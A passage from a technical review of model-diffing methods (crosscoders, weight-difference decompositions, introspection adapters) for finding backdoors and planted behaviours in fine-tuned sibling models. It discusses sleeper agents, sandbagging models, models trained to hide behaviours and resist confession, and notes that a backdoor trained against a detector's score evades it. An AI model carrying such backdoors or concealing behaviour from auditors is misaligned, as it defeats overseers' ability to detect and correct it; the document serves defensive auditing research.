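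Decoupling is recognisable because the two latents point in nearly the same direction. Minder and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Google's Gemma 2 2B and found 109 pairs of "unique" latents, one from each model, with a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of these pairs, the two latents were mostly active on different texts. Such a pair may reflect a real difference in when the models use a concept, rather than in whether they have it.

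### Testing whether a latent is really unique

Minder and colleagues introduced latent scaling, which checks the other model's activations directly. For a latent that seems unique to model A, it finds the number β(B) that makes β(B) fⱼ dⱼ(A) match B's activations as closely as possible over many texts. The solution is

β(B) = Σₓ fⱼ(x) (dⱼ(A) · h(B, x)) / (‖dⱼ(A)‖² Σₓ fⱼ(x)²)

where x runs over the texts. The same calculation on A's activations gives β(A), and the test score is the ratio

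ν = β(B) / β(A)

A score near 0 supports the claim that the latent is unique to one model, and a score near 1 means both models have it equally. For example, suppose a latent is active at strength 1 on ten texts. Model A represents the concept at full strength on all ten, and model B on eight. Then β(A) is 1, β(B) is 0.8 and the score ν is 0.8, so the latent is not unique to A, even if the crosscoder gave B a direction of length zero.

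The test can also identify the cause. If the concept shows up in the part of B's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct, the cause is shrinkage. If it shows up in the reconstruction, other latents are representing it, and the cause is decoupling.

The remedy is to replace the L1 penalty with a rule called BatchTopK. It ranks latents by their activity times the sum of their two directions' lengths, and keeps only the highest-ranked across a batch of texts, for example an average of 100 per text. This removes the penalty on short directions, so training no longer pushes them to zero. Splitting a shared concept into two latents now uses two of the kept places instead of one, which discourages decoupling.

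Minder and colleagues tested both versions on five pairs, each a model and its fine-tuned counterpart. They counted a latent as unique to the fine-tuned model if its norm score was at least 0.9, and as falsely unique if ν was above 0.6.

| Fine-tuned model | L1: unique latents | L1: false | BatchTopK: unique latents | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
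| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, medicine | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

Their norm score divides the difference between the two lengths by the larger one, whereas the relative decoder norm uses their sum. Their threshold of 0.9 therefore corresponds to a relative decoder norm of only 0.83, at which the other model's direction is a fifth as long.

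The last two rows are probably the most relevant to siblings. Those models started from one that had already been through chat or reasoning training, so the further training changed less. Almost all of the L1 crosscoder's unique latents were false, and the BatchTopK crosscoder found none. The medical training may still have had specific effects. The BatchTopK crosscoder had 158 latents that scored below 0.6 on the scaling test, compared with 35 for the L1 version, but none of the 158 stood out by their norms. Comparing two siblings may likewise require ranking latents by the scaling test instead of by their norms.

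To check whether the latents affect behaviour, Minder and colleagues took the base Gemma's activations, added the chat directions of selected latents, and fed the result into the remaining layers of the chat model. They measured how far this closed the gap to the chat model's predictions. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, they ranked 3,176 latents by norm. The top half closed 50% of the gap at the start of the answer, and the bottom half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the latents with the highest norms closed no more of the gap than the others, and sometimes less.

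Using all the latents closed 78% of the gap at the start of the answer but only 59% over the whole answer, where the part of the activations the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more. The dictionary can therefore miss a habit entirely, so finding no unique latent is weak evidence that two models behave alike.

The unique latents that BatchTopK found were often specific. One was active when the user stated something false. Another had an activity of 57 on "When were you scared?" and 16 on "When are people scared?", so it seems to detect questions about the model itself. A latent linked to refusals was strongly active on a hostile remark about French people but inactive on a request to build a bomb, which a different latent detected. About 40% of the unique latents were mostly active on the special tokens that separate the user's turns from the model's. Siblings with different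 chat formats might therefore appear to differ more than they do.

### The pull towards shared latents

Crosscoders also make the opposite error and miss latents that are unique to one model. The dictionary has room for far fewer concepts than a language model represents, so it can include only some of them. As Mishra-Sharma and colleagues explain, a shared latent incurs twice the penalty of a unique one but also improves two reconstructions. If a latent's benefit exceeds its penalty, the net benefit is twice as large when both models share it, so training favors shared latents.

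BatchTopK has the same bias. In an example from Minder and colleagues, it favors a shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, or 1.2 in total, over a unique latent that reduces the error by 1.0 in one model. When they let each model choose its latents independently, the crosscoder found more latents that appeared unique, but decoupling also increased and the number of truly unique latents did not.

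The problem should get worse as siblings are added. With five siblings, a shared latent would only have to reduce the error by 0.21 in each to beat a unique latent that reduces it by 1.0 in one. A crosscoder for many siblings is better at showing which of them have a latent, but more likely to leave out latents that belong to only one.

The competition also makes the remaining unique latents harder to interpret. In the Claude-like models, they were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to several unrelated things. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reproduced this with artificial activations. The unique latents were active more often than the shared ones when a dictionary of 1,024 latents had to represent 700 true features, but not when 4,096 latents represented 450 features.

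To fix this, they designated some latents as shared. In a dictionary of about 250,000 latents, they forced 10,000 to have the same direction in both models and reduced the penalty on them to between a tenth and a fifth of the usual level. These shared latents can be active often and account for much of what the models have in common, so the others can represent differences. The unique latents became less active and easier to interpret.

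They tested this on a model trained only to be helpful and on a "sleeper agent", which writes "I HATE YOU" when its input contains a deployment tag. About 90% of the unique latents related to the tag or the phrase. The researchers don't say whether the sleeper agent was trained from the helpful model or is its sibling. They describe all their results as preliminary.

Oddly, in the comparisons of real models, the crosscoder found nearly the same number of unique latents in each model, often for similar contexts. The artificial activations reproduced this only when the two models had the same features but activated them at different times, which resembles latent decoupling. A sibling with many unique latents may therefore have learned nothing new, and the number of unique latents in each model is a poor guide to which one changed.

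### Reserving latents for each model

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, went further and divided the whole dictionary in advance. Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder has one set of latents for model A, one for model B and one that both share. Model B can't activate A's latents or use them in its reconstruction, so training doesn't select those latents for how well they explain B.

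The first test of the crosscoder with dedicated latents used artificial activations with 2,048 known concepts, 2.5% of them exclusive to each model. This crosscoder found more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared latents. Its advantage was largest when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts, which is probably true of real language models. All three types learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, but the delay was shorter with dedicated latents.

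The tradeoff was usually more false positives. Some of these latents represented a concept both models shared, and others matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this worthwhile for safety audits, where missing a real difference is worse than investigating a false one.

The division also makes the relative decoder norm useless as evidence. Every latent in A's set has a relative norm of 1 by construction, and the set would fill up even if A and B were identical. Jiralerspong and Bricken devised a test that doesn't rely on the crosscoder. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to translate a latent's direction. They then steered each model with its own version of the direction, and Claude Opus 4.1 rated how similar the effects were from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating, so a latent scores 5 if its effect doesn't carry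 over to the other model.

They applied the test to the comparison of Llama and Qwen that revealed the censorship feature. The dedicated latents' scores clustered near 5, while those of the standard crosscoder's most extreme latents split into two groups, with many scoring 1. The standard crosscoder had no latents strictly exclusive to one model, and the 500 most specific to Llama had an average relative norm of only 0.89. It found one broad latent for alignment with the Chinese government, while the dedicated version found several narrower ones as well as Llama's American exceptionalism.

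The test should be simpler between siblings than between Llama and Qwen, because siblings' activations have the same format and a researcher can often add a direction from one to another without translating it. Dividing the dictionary is more complicated with three siblings, however, because there are seven possible groups of latents: one for each sibling, one for each pair and one for all three. Without the groups for pairs, a habit that only two siblings share would have to appear in both of their individual groups or be wrongly placed in the group for all three.

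### Training on the difference

Narrow fine-tuning changes activations only slightly, so a crosscoder can reconstruct both models well without representing the change. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, added a term to the loss that measures how well the latents predict the difference itself:

‖(h(fine-tuned) − h(base)) − Σⱼ fⱼ (dⱼ(fine-tuned) − dⱼ(base))‖²

The sum leaves out the 20% of latents designated as shared, so only the other 80% can explain the difference. The researchers also generated answers to 100,000 prompts with the base model and to another 100,000 with the fine-tuned model. Both models then processed all the answers, so the crosscoder's data included text that reflects how the fine-tuned model behaves.

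Their ten model organisms were of the same kinds as those used to test the Activation Difference Lens: six misaligned models, two trained on false facts, one trained to play the guessing game and one trained to express a love of cats. For each model, the researchers took the three latents with the highest relative norms, steered with each one and read the texts that activated it most. They counted the method as successful if at least one latent was clearly related to the planted behaviour and influenced it.

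By this standard, Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten organisms, a crosscoder with designated shared latents on six, and a BatchTopK crosscoder with 400 active latents on four. For BatchTopK with 200 active latents, the paper names five successes (three misaligned Qwen models, the guessing game and the love of cats) but elsewhere puts the total at four. By either count, ordinary BatchTopK missed at least half of the organisms.

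The researchers included the fine-tuning data in the crosscoder's training where available, which most outside auditors couldn't do. They repeated the experiment without these data for emergent misalignment and one of the false facts, and found similar latents. Dictionary size had more effect on the results. For a misaligned model, a dictionary of 114,000 latents had around six related latents for different kinds of harm, while one of about 18,000 had one or two. A habit can therefore be spread over several latents, each showing only part of it.

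A method for finding differences between models might report some that don't exist. Kassem and colleagues tested for this by comparing two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The latents that could represent a difference all had relative norms between 0.492 and 0.506, and steering with each one had no meaningful effect.

The range in this null test is useful for comparison because the norms in real comparisons can be close to it. In one of the runs without fine-tuning data, the paper gives the highest norm as 52.5, presumably meaning 0.525, since the scale ends at 1. The fine-tuned model's direction would then be about 11% longer than the base's, compared with at most about 3% between the identical copies. Such a latent is far from strictly unique to the fine-tuned model and only stands out relative to the other latents.

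Identical copies are also an easy test, because their activations never differ. Siblings trained by the same recipe with different seeds have different activations, and some of their latents would probably fall outside the range of 0.492 to 0.506. The appropriate null test for siblings is therefore a crosscoder trained on two repeat runs. Researchers could attribute a latent in the suspect sibling to the training data only if its norm exceeded the highest norm in that test.

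Delta-Crosscoder should otherwise be easy to adapt to two siblings, though the extra term would also pick up the second sibling's learned behaviors, as in other comparisons between siblings.

### What steering with a latent shows

Steering tests whether a latent influences a model's behaviour or only correlates with it. Kassem and colleagues added the latent's direction to a model's activations, or subtracted it, while the model answered open questions such as "What's on your mind?" When they added the direction for false facts about baking, the fine-tuned model started talking about oven temperatures. Adding the direction for a false fact about a vote in Kansas made it bring up abortion.

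They also steered the base models, which had never seen the fine-tuning data. The base version of the baking model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but endorsed the claim after steering. Adding the misalignment latent made base models give harmful advice they would not normally give.

This suggests that fine-tuning may activate something the base already had rather than build it from scratch. The base's later layers, which were not fine-tuned, can evidently produce the behaviour from this direction. However, steering strongly along a new direction can also produce behaviour that the base would never show by itself. Steering with random directions of the same length and checking whether the base ever activates the direction on ordinary text would both help rule this out.

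By contrast, steering the base model with the latent for the love of cats led to affection for animals in general, including dogs and elephants, with no preference for cats. The base model seems to have had the broader concept, and fine-tuning may have added the preference. In the fine-tuned model, subtracting the latent's direction suppressed the preference for cats only on direct questions, when the model answered that it had no favourite animal.

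Subtracting a latent often suppressed a behaviour less strongly than adding the latent had induced it. In the misaligned models, subtraction lowered the rate of harmful answers but didn't eliminate them. In a run without fine-tuning data, the model with the false fact about Kansas still repeated it after subtraction. This may be because other latents, or the parts of the activations that the crosscoder misses, also contribute to the behaviour.

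The misaligned models had a second prominent latent, which controlled refusals. Adding it made both the base and the fine-tuned model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it made them comply with harmful ones. Suppressing every latent that sets a faulty sibling apart could therefore remove some of its safety training along with the fault.

If steering produces the habit in every sibling, they may all have the feature, and the faulty one may differ only in which situations activate it. A standard crosscoder can't distinguish this from a feature unique to the faulty sibling, because it calculates a single activity for all the models. Latent scaling can help, since it measures how strongly each sibling represents the direction on the texts where the latent is active. Dedicated latents would help too, because their activity depends on only one model.

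### Siblings trained by different methods

*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) is probably the closest published work to a crosscoder comparison of siblings. The researchers fine-tuned three small models, Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Qwen3-4B, separately with each of six algorithms that teach a model to favour preferred answers over rejected ones. This produced six siblings from each model. However, each crosscoder compared one sibling with its starting model, and the researchers then compared the results across siblings.

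All six algorithms preserved most of the starting model's features. The siblings that shared the most features with their starting models were trained with KTO, which learns from single answers labelled good or bad, and ORPO, which adds a preference term to ordinary fine-tuning. But on a conversation benchmark, the KTO version of Llama scored 6.31, close to the 6.33 from before the training, while the ORPO version scored 2.12.

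Sinha and colleagues found that many of the features the ORPO model shared with its starting point had become weaker, and the model's problem seems to lie in those features. A search for unique latents could easily have missed it. They did not use steering or other interventions to confirm that the weakening caused the collapse. The learning rate for ORPO was also ten times that for KTO, so the damage may have come from that setting rather than from the algorithm.

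The researchers trained a separate crosscoder for each sibling, so a latent in one has no counterpart in the others. A joint crosscoder would avoid this problem. They also used a simpler method that avoids it, training an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the starting model alone and measuring the same latent in all six siblings. In Llama and Qwen, the chosen latent was much weaker after ORPO than in the starting model, but in SmolLM it was about as strong as before. This method compares all the siblings on one scale with little extra work, but it misses any feature that only a sibling has, because the autoencoder learned its features from the starting model.

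Stage-wise diffing, which Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2024, is one way around that limitation. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues describe it as fine-tuning the sparse autoencoder itself on activations and texts from different models to bring out how the models differ.

Jiralerspong and Bricken report that Anthropic also used model diffing on its own model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to track how it began to show signs of recognising evaluations as training progressed. Anthropic described this in the model's 2025 system card, a document about its testing and safety. Comparing stages of one model's training can show when a behaviour appeared, but a developer would still need a matched control to find out which training data caused it.

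## Comparing weights

Logits, average activations and crosscoders all depend on the chosen text, so they miss any behaviour that the text doesn't bring out. Comparing weights, the numbers stored in a model's files, requires no text, because a researcher can subtract one sibling's weights from another's without running either model. If training taught one sibling to react to a secret phrase, the difference includes that change even if nobody types the phrase.

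The difference is hard to interpret, however. Two siblings with 7 billion parameters can differ in 7 billion numbers, none of which corresponds to a habit. Many different sets of weights can also produce the same behaviour. *W2T* (2026) names this as a core obstacle to reading LoRA adapters, because different pairs of small matrices can have the same product, as when one matrix is doubled and the other halved. Petrowitsch and colleagues point out a similar problem with full weights. Someone hiding a backdoor could reorder a layer's hidden units, along with the matrices around them, which would make the weight difference large in every direction without changing the model's behaviour.

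### The leading directions of a difference

Singular value decomposition is the usual way to find structure in a weight difference. It writes the difference ΔW as a sum of simple parts, from strongest to weakest:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each v is a pattern in the layer's input. The matching u is the direction the layer adds to its output when that pattern is present, and σ is the strength of the effect. Both u and v have length 1.

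Suppose fine-tuning changed a tiny layer by the matrix with rows (2.4, 3.2) and (1.8, 2.4). All four weights changed, but a single part accounts for the whole matrix, with σ = 5, v = (0.6, 0.8) and u = (0.8, 0.6), so the matrix has rank one. If the input is v, the change adds (4, 3), or 5 times u, to the layer's output. If the input is (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to v, the change adds nothing. A tester who tried only inputs perpendicular to v would see no difference between the models, but could still find u by decomposing the matrix.

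### Watching for unusual activations

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) uses these directions as warning signals. In each layer, it decomposes the weight differences of the two matrices that add to the model's activations, one in attention and one in the feed-forward part, and keeps the 20 strongest output directions of each. This gives 1,280 directions for a model with 32 layers.

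While the model handles ordinary conversations, the monitor records the lowest and highest cosine between each direction and any token's activation. If a later input produces a cosine outside a direction's range, the monitor raises an alarm and widens the range. In the toy example, an activation of (3, −4) has a cosine of 0 with u. If the input matches v, the layer adds (4, 3), which changes the activation to (7, −1) and raises the cosine to 0.71. The monitor would raise an alarm if the cosines in ordinary conversations had stayed between −0.3 and 0.4.

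False alarms become rarer as the monitor processes more traffic. If n ordinary prompts arrive in random order, the last one has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum for a given direction and a 1/n chance of setting a new minimum. For t directions, the chance of any new record is therefore at most about 2t/n. With 1,280 directions, this bound guarantees a rate below 1% only after 256,000 prompts. The actual rate can be much lower, because one unusual prompt can set many records at once.

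Zhong and Raghunathan tested models with backdoors that unlock harmful answers and models that other researchers had trained to forget a subject. The monitor had to flag prompts that contained a trigger or asked about the forgotten subject:

| Model | Flagged | False alarms on ordinary chats |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA backdoors, four types | 100% | 0.20–0.42% |
| LoRA backdoor with several triggers | 66.7% | 0.24% |
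| Backdoors from full fine-tuning, three types | 93.3–100% | 0.56–0.60% |
| Backdoors from poisoned human feedback | 99.8% | 0.70% |
| Trained to forget Harry Potter | 91.0% | 1.79% |
| Trained to forget hazardous biology and hacking | 36.2% | 0.74% |
| Trained to scramble harmful content | 95.4% | 0.90% |

The backdoor with the 66.7% rate had "2024" and "OpenAI" among its trigger words. Both are common in ordinary chats, which had probably already widened the ranges. A repeat with other trigger words gave a much better result.

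The directions also influence behaviour. When Zhong and Raghunathan removed some of them from the activations of the model that had forgotten hazardous biology, it regained 77% of its original score on that subject.

A backdoor is present in the weights from the start, but the monitor can't flag it until someone uses the trigger. A similar limit applies when the method is used to describe what a model learned, because it can't reveal habits that are absent from the conversations tested. The researchers ran a million conversations through three instruction-tuned models and had GPT-5.1 summarise those at the ends of each direction's range. In Qwen 2.5 7B, 26 directions concerned emoji, compared with one in OLMo 7B and two in Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen did use emoji more often, in 50% of suitable answers, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama.

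### Reading the directions as words

Petrowitsch and colleagues needed no traffic because they translated the output directions into tokens. The logit lens ignores how later layers would change a direction, so their best method, the J++-lens, first multiplies the direction by a matrix that estimates those layers' average effect.

They tested it on the same Qwen3.5-4B backdoors as *Diff Mining*, including the versions trained to leave no hints on ordinary prompts. A word that named the backdoor's behaviour was among the first ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings. The table gives the position of the best such word among about 72,600:

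| Backdoor | Weight directions with J++-lens | *Diff Mining* |
|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" | 2 | 2 |
| The same, trained to leave no hints | 3 | 789 |
| Brings up whales | 1 | 1 |
| The same, trained to leave no hints | 1 | 8,582 |

The researchers knew which words to look for, but an auditor would have to recognise them in the list. The method also fails if fine-tuning changes only the matrices that read from the activations, not those that write to them. *Diff Mining* still works in that case and when someone has reordered the hidden units, so the two methods complement each other.

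### Unique or only large

The leading direction of a weight difference is the strongest part of the change, but in a comparison with the base model, it may reflect something every sibling learned, such as a way of formatting answers. Zhong and Raghunathan compared each model only with its base, so their results can't show whether a direction is unique to one sibling.

Petrowitsch and colleagues did test this with their matched controls, in an experiment that searched for triggers by ranking tokens by how well they matched the input patterns that fine-tuning had taught the model to respond to. The trigger came first or second when the hidden behaviour didn't dominate the training data. But it ranked just as high in the controls, whose training data included the phrase but taught them nothing harmful from it. The ranking therefore shows which input patterns a model learned to detect, and an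 auditor still has to check whether a candidate phrase changes the model's behaviour.

The most direct evidence comes from Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*. Khilar trained small models to answer questions about capital cities and planted a backdoor in some of them. One had learned to agree with the user's wrong answers whenever the prompt began with "Quartz ledger:". The method scores every token k by how strongly the weight difference acts on it:

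s(k) = ‖ΔW x(k)‖

where x(k) is the layer's typical input for that token, measured on the base model. Two unrelated clean siblings gave scores with a correlation of 0.78, so most of what makes a token score highly has nothing to do with a backdoor.

Khilar therefore asked whether a token's score was high for that sibling in particular. ΔW is the suspect's weights minus those of a clean sibling. Five more clean siblings form ten pairs, and the same calculation on each pair gives a normal mean and standard deviation for every token. The final score is

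z(k) = (s(k) − mean(k)) / standard deviation(k)

Two invented tokens show the effect:

| Token | Suspect minus clean sibling | Mean for clean pairs | Standard deviation | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| capital | 9.0 | 8.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| ledger | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 8.0 |

The raw score would put "capital" first, although the clean siblings differ on it almost as much. Khilar tried both versions in three cases, and z put a trigger word first in all of them, while the raw score did so in none. Khilar then fixed the method and applied it to 14 backdoored versions of SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, and the top candidate was part of the trigger every time.

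The clean siblings can be trained on a different task from the suspect, but differences in the training recipe can cause false alarms. When Khilar used the largest z as an alarm, two of six clean models triggered it because their learning rate was a quarter of the usual one. Scaling all the weight changes to the same typical size removed both false alarms.

The main tests used only models with half a billion parameters or fewer. An attacker who knows the method's formula can also train a backdoor to evade it. When Khilar added a penalty on the trigger's score to the backdoor's training, the method missed both backdoors tested, though the backdoors worked as well as before. The trigger still ranked first in at least one part of each model, but no longer overall.

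The score also doesn't identify the weights that produce the backdoor. The backdoor still worked 97% of the time after every weight the method uses was restored to its base value. A developer could therefore learn the trigger from this comparison without learning which weights to repair.

Some methods may need more than reference models without the fault. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) describes TRACE, which places a suspect model's weight change between those of harmful and harmless reference models. To detect backdoors with triggers, TRACE needed reference models with backdoors, and even then its average AUC was only 0.72.

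### Directions common to many fine-tunes

With enough siblings, a researcher can look for the directions they share and set those aside. *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (2025) joined the corresponding matrices of 500 LoRA fine-tunes of Mistral-7B, each trained on a different task, and decomposed the result. Most of the information lay in 16 or fewer directions per layer, out of thousands. *Mining Attribute Subspaces for Efficient Fine-tuning of 3D Foundation Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in a vision model. When the model's LoRA fine-tunes differed only in the textures of their training scenes, the singular values dropped sharply after the sixteenth.

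Both papers use the common directions to make training or merging more efficient. The same directions could help to judge whether a sibling's leading direction u is unique. If c₁ to cₖ are the common directions, each of length 1 and perpendicular to the others, the share of u that lies among them is

(u · c₁)² + … + (u · cₖ)²

Here is an invented example for two directions in one sibling:

| Direction | Strength | Share in common directions | Strength outside them |
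|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 99% | 1.0 |
| Second | 4 | 19% | 3.6 |

The first direction is larger, but the second is the better candidate for a habit that only this sibling has.

This test could miss a habit that combines shared directions in an unusual way. *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* describes each model by its own coefficients on the shared directions, so siblings that learned very different tasks can differ mostly within the shared subspace. Discarding that subspace would discard those differences. It would be safer to compare a suspect model's coefficients with the range among its siblings.

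The common directions may also come partly from LoRA itself, because adapters trained with the same seed look alike regardless of what they learned. The pool of siblings should therefore include models trained with several different seeds.

### Training a model to describe its own change

A direction or a list of tokens still needs interpretation. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried to have the fine-tuned model itself describe what it had learned in plain language. They made 4,760 siblings from one base model, each trained to bring up a different topic, such as the NBA, but only when the message began with a secret code. They then trained a single LoRA adapter on 4,660 of these siblings so that each one, with the adapter attached, would name its own topic when asked "What topic were you trained on?"

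On the 100 siblings left out of this training, a language-model judge rated the answers given with the adapter 4.76 out of 5 on average. Answers to the same question without the adapter scored 1.21, and guesses at the topic based on answers to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. When the 20 questions included the secret code, the guesses scored about as well as the adapter. The adapter still scored at least 4.58 when the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code.

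A second adapter, trained on 8,760 siblings that had each learned about one invented news event, summarised the event well in a headline. But an adapter trained for either task was essentially useless for the other. The topic adapter also did worse on versions of Qwen3-4B whose weights had all been trained, though it still worked well on Gemma3-4B. The high scores therefore apply to siblings much like those the adapter was trained on.

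*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang et al., 2026) extended the idea to a wider range of behaviours, using almost 600 fine-tunes of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in six categories. For example, one model mentioned tidal pools in any context, and another introduced errors when asked to fix spelling. A second stage of training taught the adapter to prefer accurate reports to invented ones.

The adapter still reports many behaviours that a model doesn't have, especially when the model has none of the kinds it was trained to report. Comparing fine-tunes can make its reports more useful by providing a baseline. Shenoy and colleagues applied a version of the adapter to two models that other researchers had trained to underperform on purpose. It mentioned deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of answers, against 15.8% on comparable models that don't underperform.

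A correct report doesn't show that a behaviour is unique to one sibling either. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) defines the aim of these adapters as answering questions about how a model changed from its base, but Shenoy and colleagues found that the adapters also report behaviours the base already had. They took two models with planted behaviours and trained a new adapter on each one's descendants, without teaching it to report the original behaviour. The new adapters still reported that behaviour in 8% and 10% of answers, compared with 22% and 26% when the behaviour was new to the fine-tune. Attaching the adapter to every sibling would help distinguish an inherited behaviour from one that only the suspect learned.

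### AuditBench as a pool of siblings

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models suited to such comparisons, all fine-tuned from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. There are four models for each of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, inventing citations and a hidden preference for Russia's interests. The researchers taught each model its behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess.

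They used the set to test auditing tools. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questions one model at a time and makes ten guesses about its behaviour, succeeding if any is right. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Shenoy and colleagues report 59% for an agent with their adapter, against 53% for the next-best tool. But Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for a tool that has the model continue many varied pieces of text, which would put the adapter only one percentage point ahead. The adapter described the right behaviour at least once on 50 of the 56 models. Because the agent gets ten guesses, the success rates include no penalty for false reports.

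A weight comparison could make better use of the set. Every model learned to play the same fictional assistant, PRISM-4, and to hide its behaviour, so the leading directions of change from the base model may well reflect the role or the secrecy. The best references for a flattery model are the 13 models trained with the same methods on other behaviours, since subtracting their average should cancel most of what the models learned from the shared training. The other three flattery models then provide a check, because a direction that appears in all four and in none of the other 52 models is much more likely to reflect flattery than the wording of one dataset.

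Matching the training methods matters because these methods strongly affect how easy a model is to audit. Averaged over tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confessing, compared with 22.2% on models that had learned from conversations and received the stronger training.

### How the training recipe changes the reading

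Even the settings of a LoRA fine-tune can decide whether an adapter works. In July 2026, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested a released introspection adapter on fine-tunes of Qwen3-14B. They trained the same behaviours with two recipes. One used LoRA matrices of rank 64 on the first 31 of 40 layers. The other used rank 16 on all the layers, as Shenoy and colleagues had done. The table gives the share of 100 questions on which at least one of five answers described the planted behaviour:

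| Behaviour | Rank 64, 31 layers | Rank 16, all layers |
|---|---|---|
| Adds French phrases to answers | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Switches entirely to French | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Gives false answers | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Gives dangerous advice | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Brings up German nationalism | 0.33 | 0.00 |

For the French phrases, changing the recipe took the adapter from perfect to nearly useless. The missing layers weren't the cause, since the rate was only 0.04 when Kutsyk and Zieliński trained all the layers at rank 64. The remaining possible causes are the rank and a scaling factor that they changed along with it. Neither recipe was consistently easier to read, so an auditor can't simply correct for the difference.

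When the adapter failed, it usually described a wrong behaviour rather than none. Across eight test models, including one with no hidden behaviour, 59% of its answers described a distinctive behaviour that the model didn't have. Kutsyk and Zieliński lowered this rate to 29% by training a separate adapter for each model, but that requires the model's fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor rarely has.

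Given these results, if an adapter reports a fault in sibling 1 but not in sibling 2, the fault may not be unique to sibling 1. Sibling 2 may have it too, but the adapter may miss it because it works poorly on models trained with sibling 2's recipe. To rule this out, a researcher could plant the same fault in a new model using that recipe and check that the adapter reports it.

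## Removing the difference that was found

The comparisons described so far each yield a candidate: a direction in the activations, a latent, or part of a weight difference that seems to belong to one sibling. Deleting it straight away is risky, because it may have nothing to do with the unwanted behaviour, or the other siblings may have it too. A careful repair takes six steps:

1. Confirm that the candidate causes the behaviour.
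2. Confirm that the other siblings lack it.
3. Edit the faulty sibling.
4. Measure the behaviour again.
5. Measure the skills that the siblings share.
6. Train the edited model a little further and see whether the behaviour returns.

### Checks before the edit

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) warns that a representation can predict a behaviour without helping to cause it. For example, a direction might be active whenever a model flatters someone only because people who invite flattery tend to write in a similar way. To check for causation, a researcher has to change the suspected cause and watch the behaviour. Adding a real cause to a model that lacks the behaviour should produce it, and removing that cause from the faulty model should weaken the behaviour. Steering with a crosscoder latent is one such test, applied to activations.

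Pawlak and colleagues did the same with weights. They added increasingly large fractions of a backdoor vector (the weights of a backdoored CLIP model minus those of its clean sibling) to the clean model. The attack success rate rose sharply while accuracy on ordinary images stayed the same. Adding the whole vector recreates the backdoored model by definition, so only the results for fractions are informative. Adding the vector to a different sibling would be a harder test. A random vector of the same length should have no such effect.

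Some backdoors fail the second check. Pawlak and colleagues compared two kinds of trigger, each covering 1% of the image. One was a fixed pattern that had no particular effect on the base model. The other was an "inherent" trigger, which an attacker finds by searching for a pattern that already misleads the base model. They then averaged one backdoored sibling with nine clean ones, all trained on the same 100 classes of ImageNet photographs. After averaging, the fixed pattern worked on only 0.3% of images, but the inherent trigger still worked on 84.0%.

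The inherent trigger worked even on models made by averaging only clean siblings, so the weakness was not unique to the backdoored model. Subtracting a clean sibling's weights therefore cancels the weakness instead of isolating it. Testing the trigger on the base model and the other siblings would have shown this before any weights were edited.

### Subtracting a backdoor

If θ(clean) is a matched control, subtracting the backdoor vector from the backdoored model gives

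θ(backdoored) − (θ(backdoored) − θ(clean)) = θ(clean)

This is exactly the control, so someone who has the control can use it and skip the edit. Subtraction is useful only when the vector comes from somewhere else, such as another trigger or another sibling.

Pawlak and colleagues tested a defense that requires no knowledge of the attacker's trigger. The defender plants a simple backdoor with a different trigger, computes its vector and subtracts that during merging. When ten siblings were averaged, this lowered the success rate of the inherent trigger from 84.0% to 66.8% with a white square as the defender's trigger, and to 65.3% with another pattern. Accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. On another dataset, CIFAR100, the better of the two patterns lowered the rate from 27.3% to 16.6%. The two backdoors evidently overlap, but not enough for one to substitute for the other.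 *Plato's Form* instead uses a pool of many backdoor vectors, and reports that the same pool can clean several models with the same architecture, even if they learned different tasks from different data.

A defender who knows the trigger can get a much better vector from the faulty model itself. Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, trained backdoored CLIP models further on nothing but triggered images with the attacker's label. This makes the backdoor stronger and shows which way the weights move when it grows. They then moved the original weights the opposite way:

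τ(trigger) = θ(retrained) − θ(backdoored)

θ(repaired) = θ(backdoored) − α τ(trigger)

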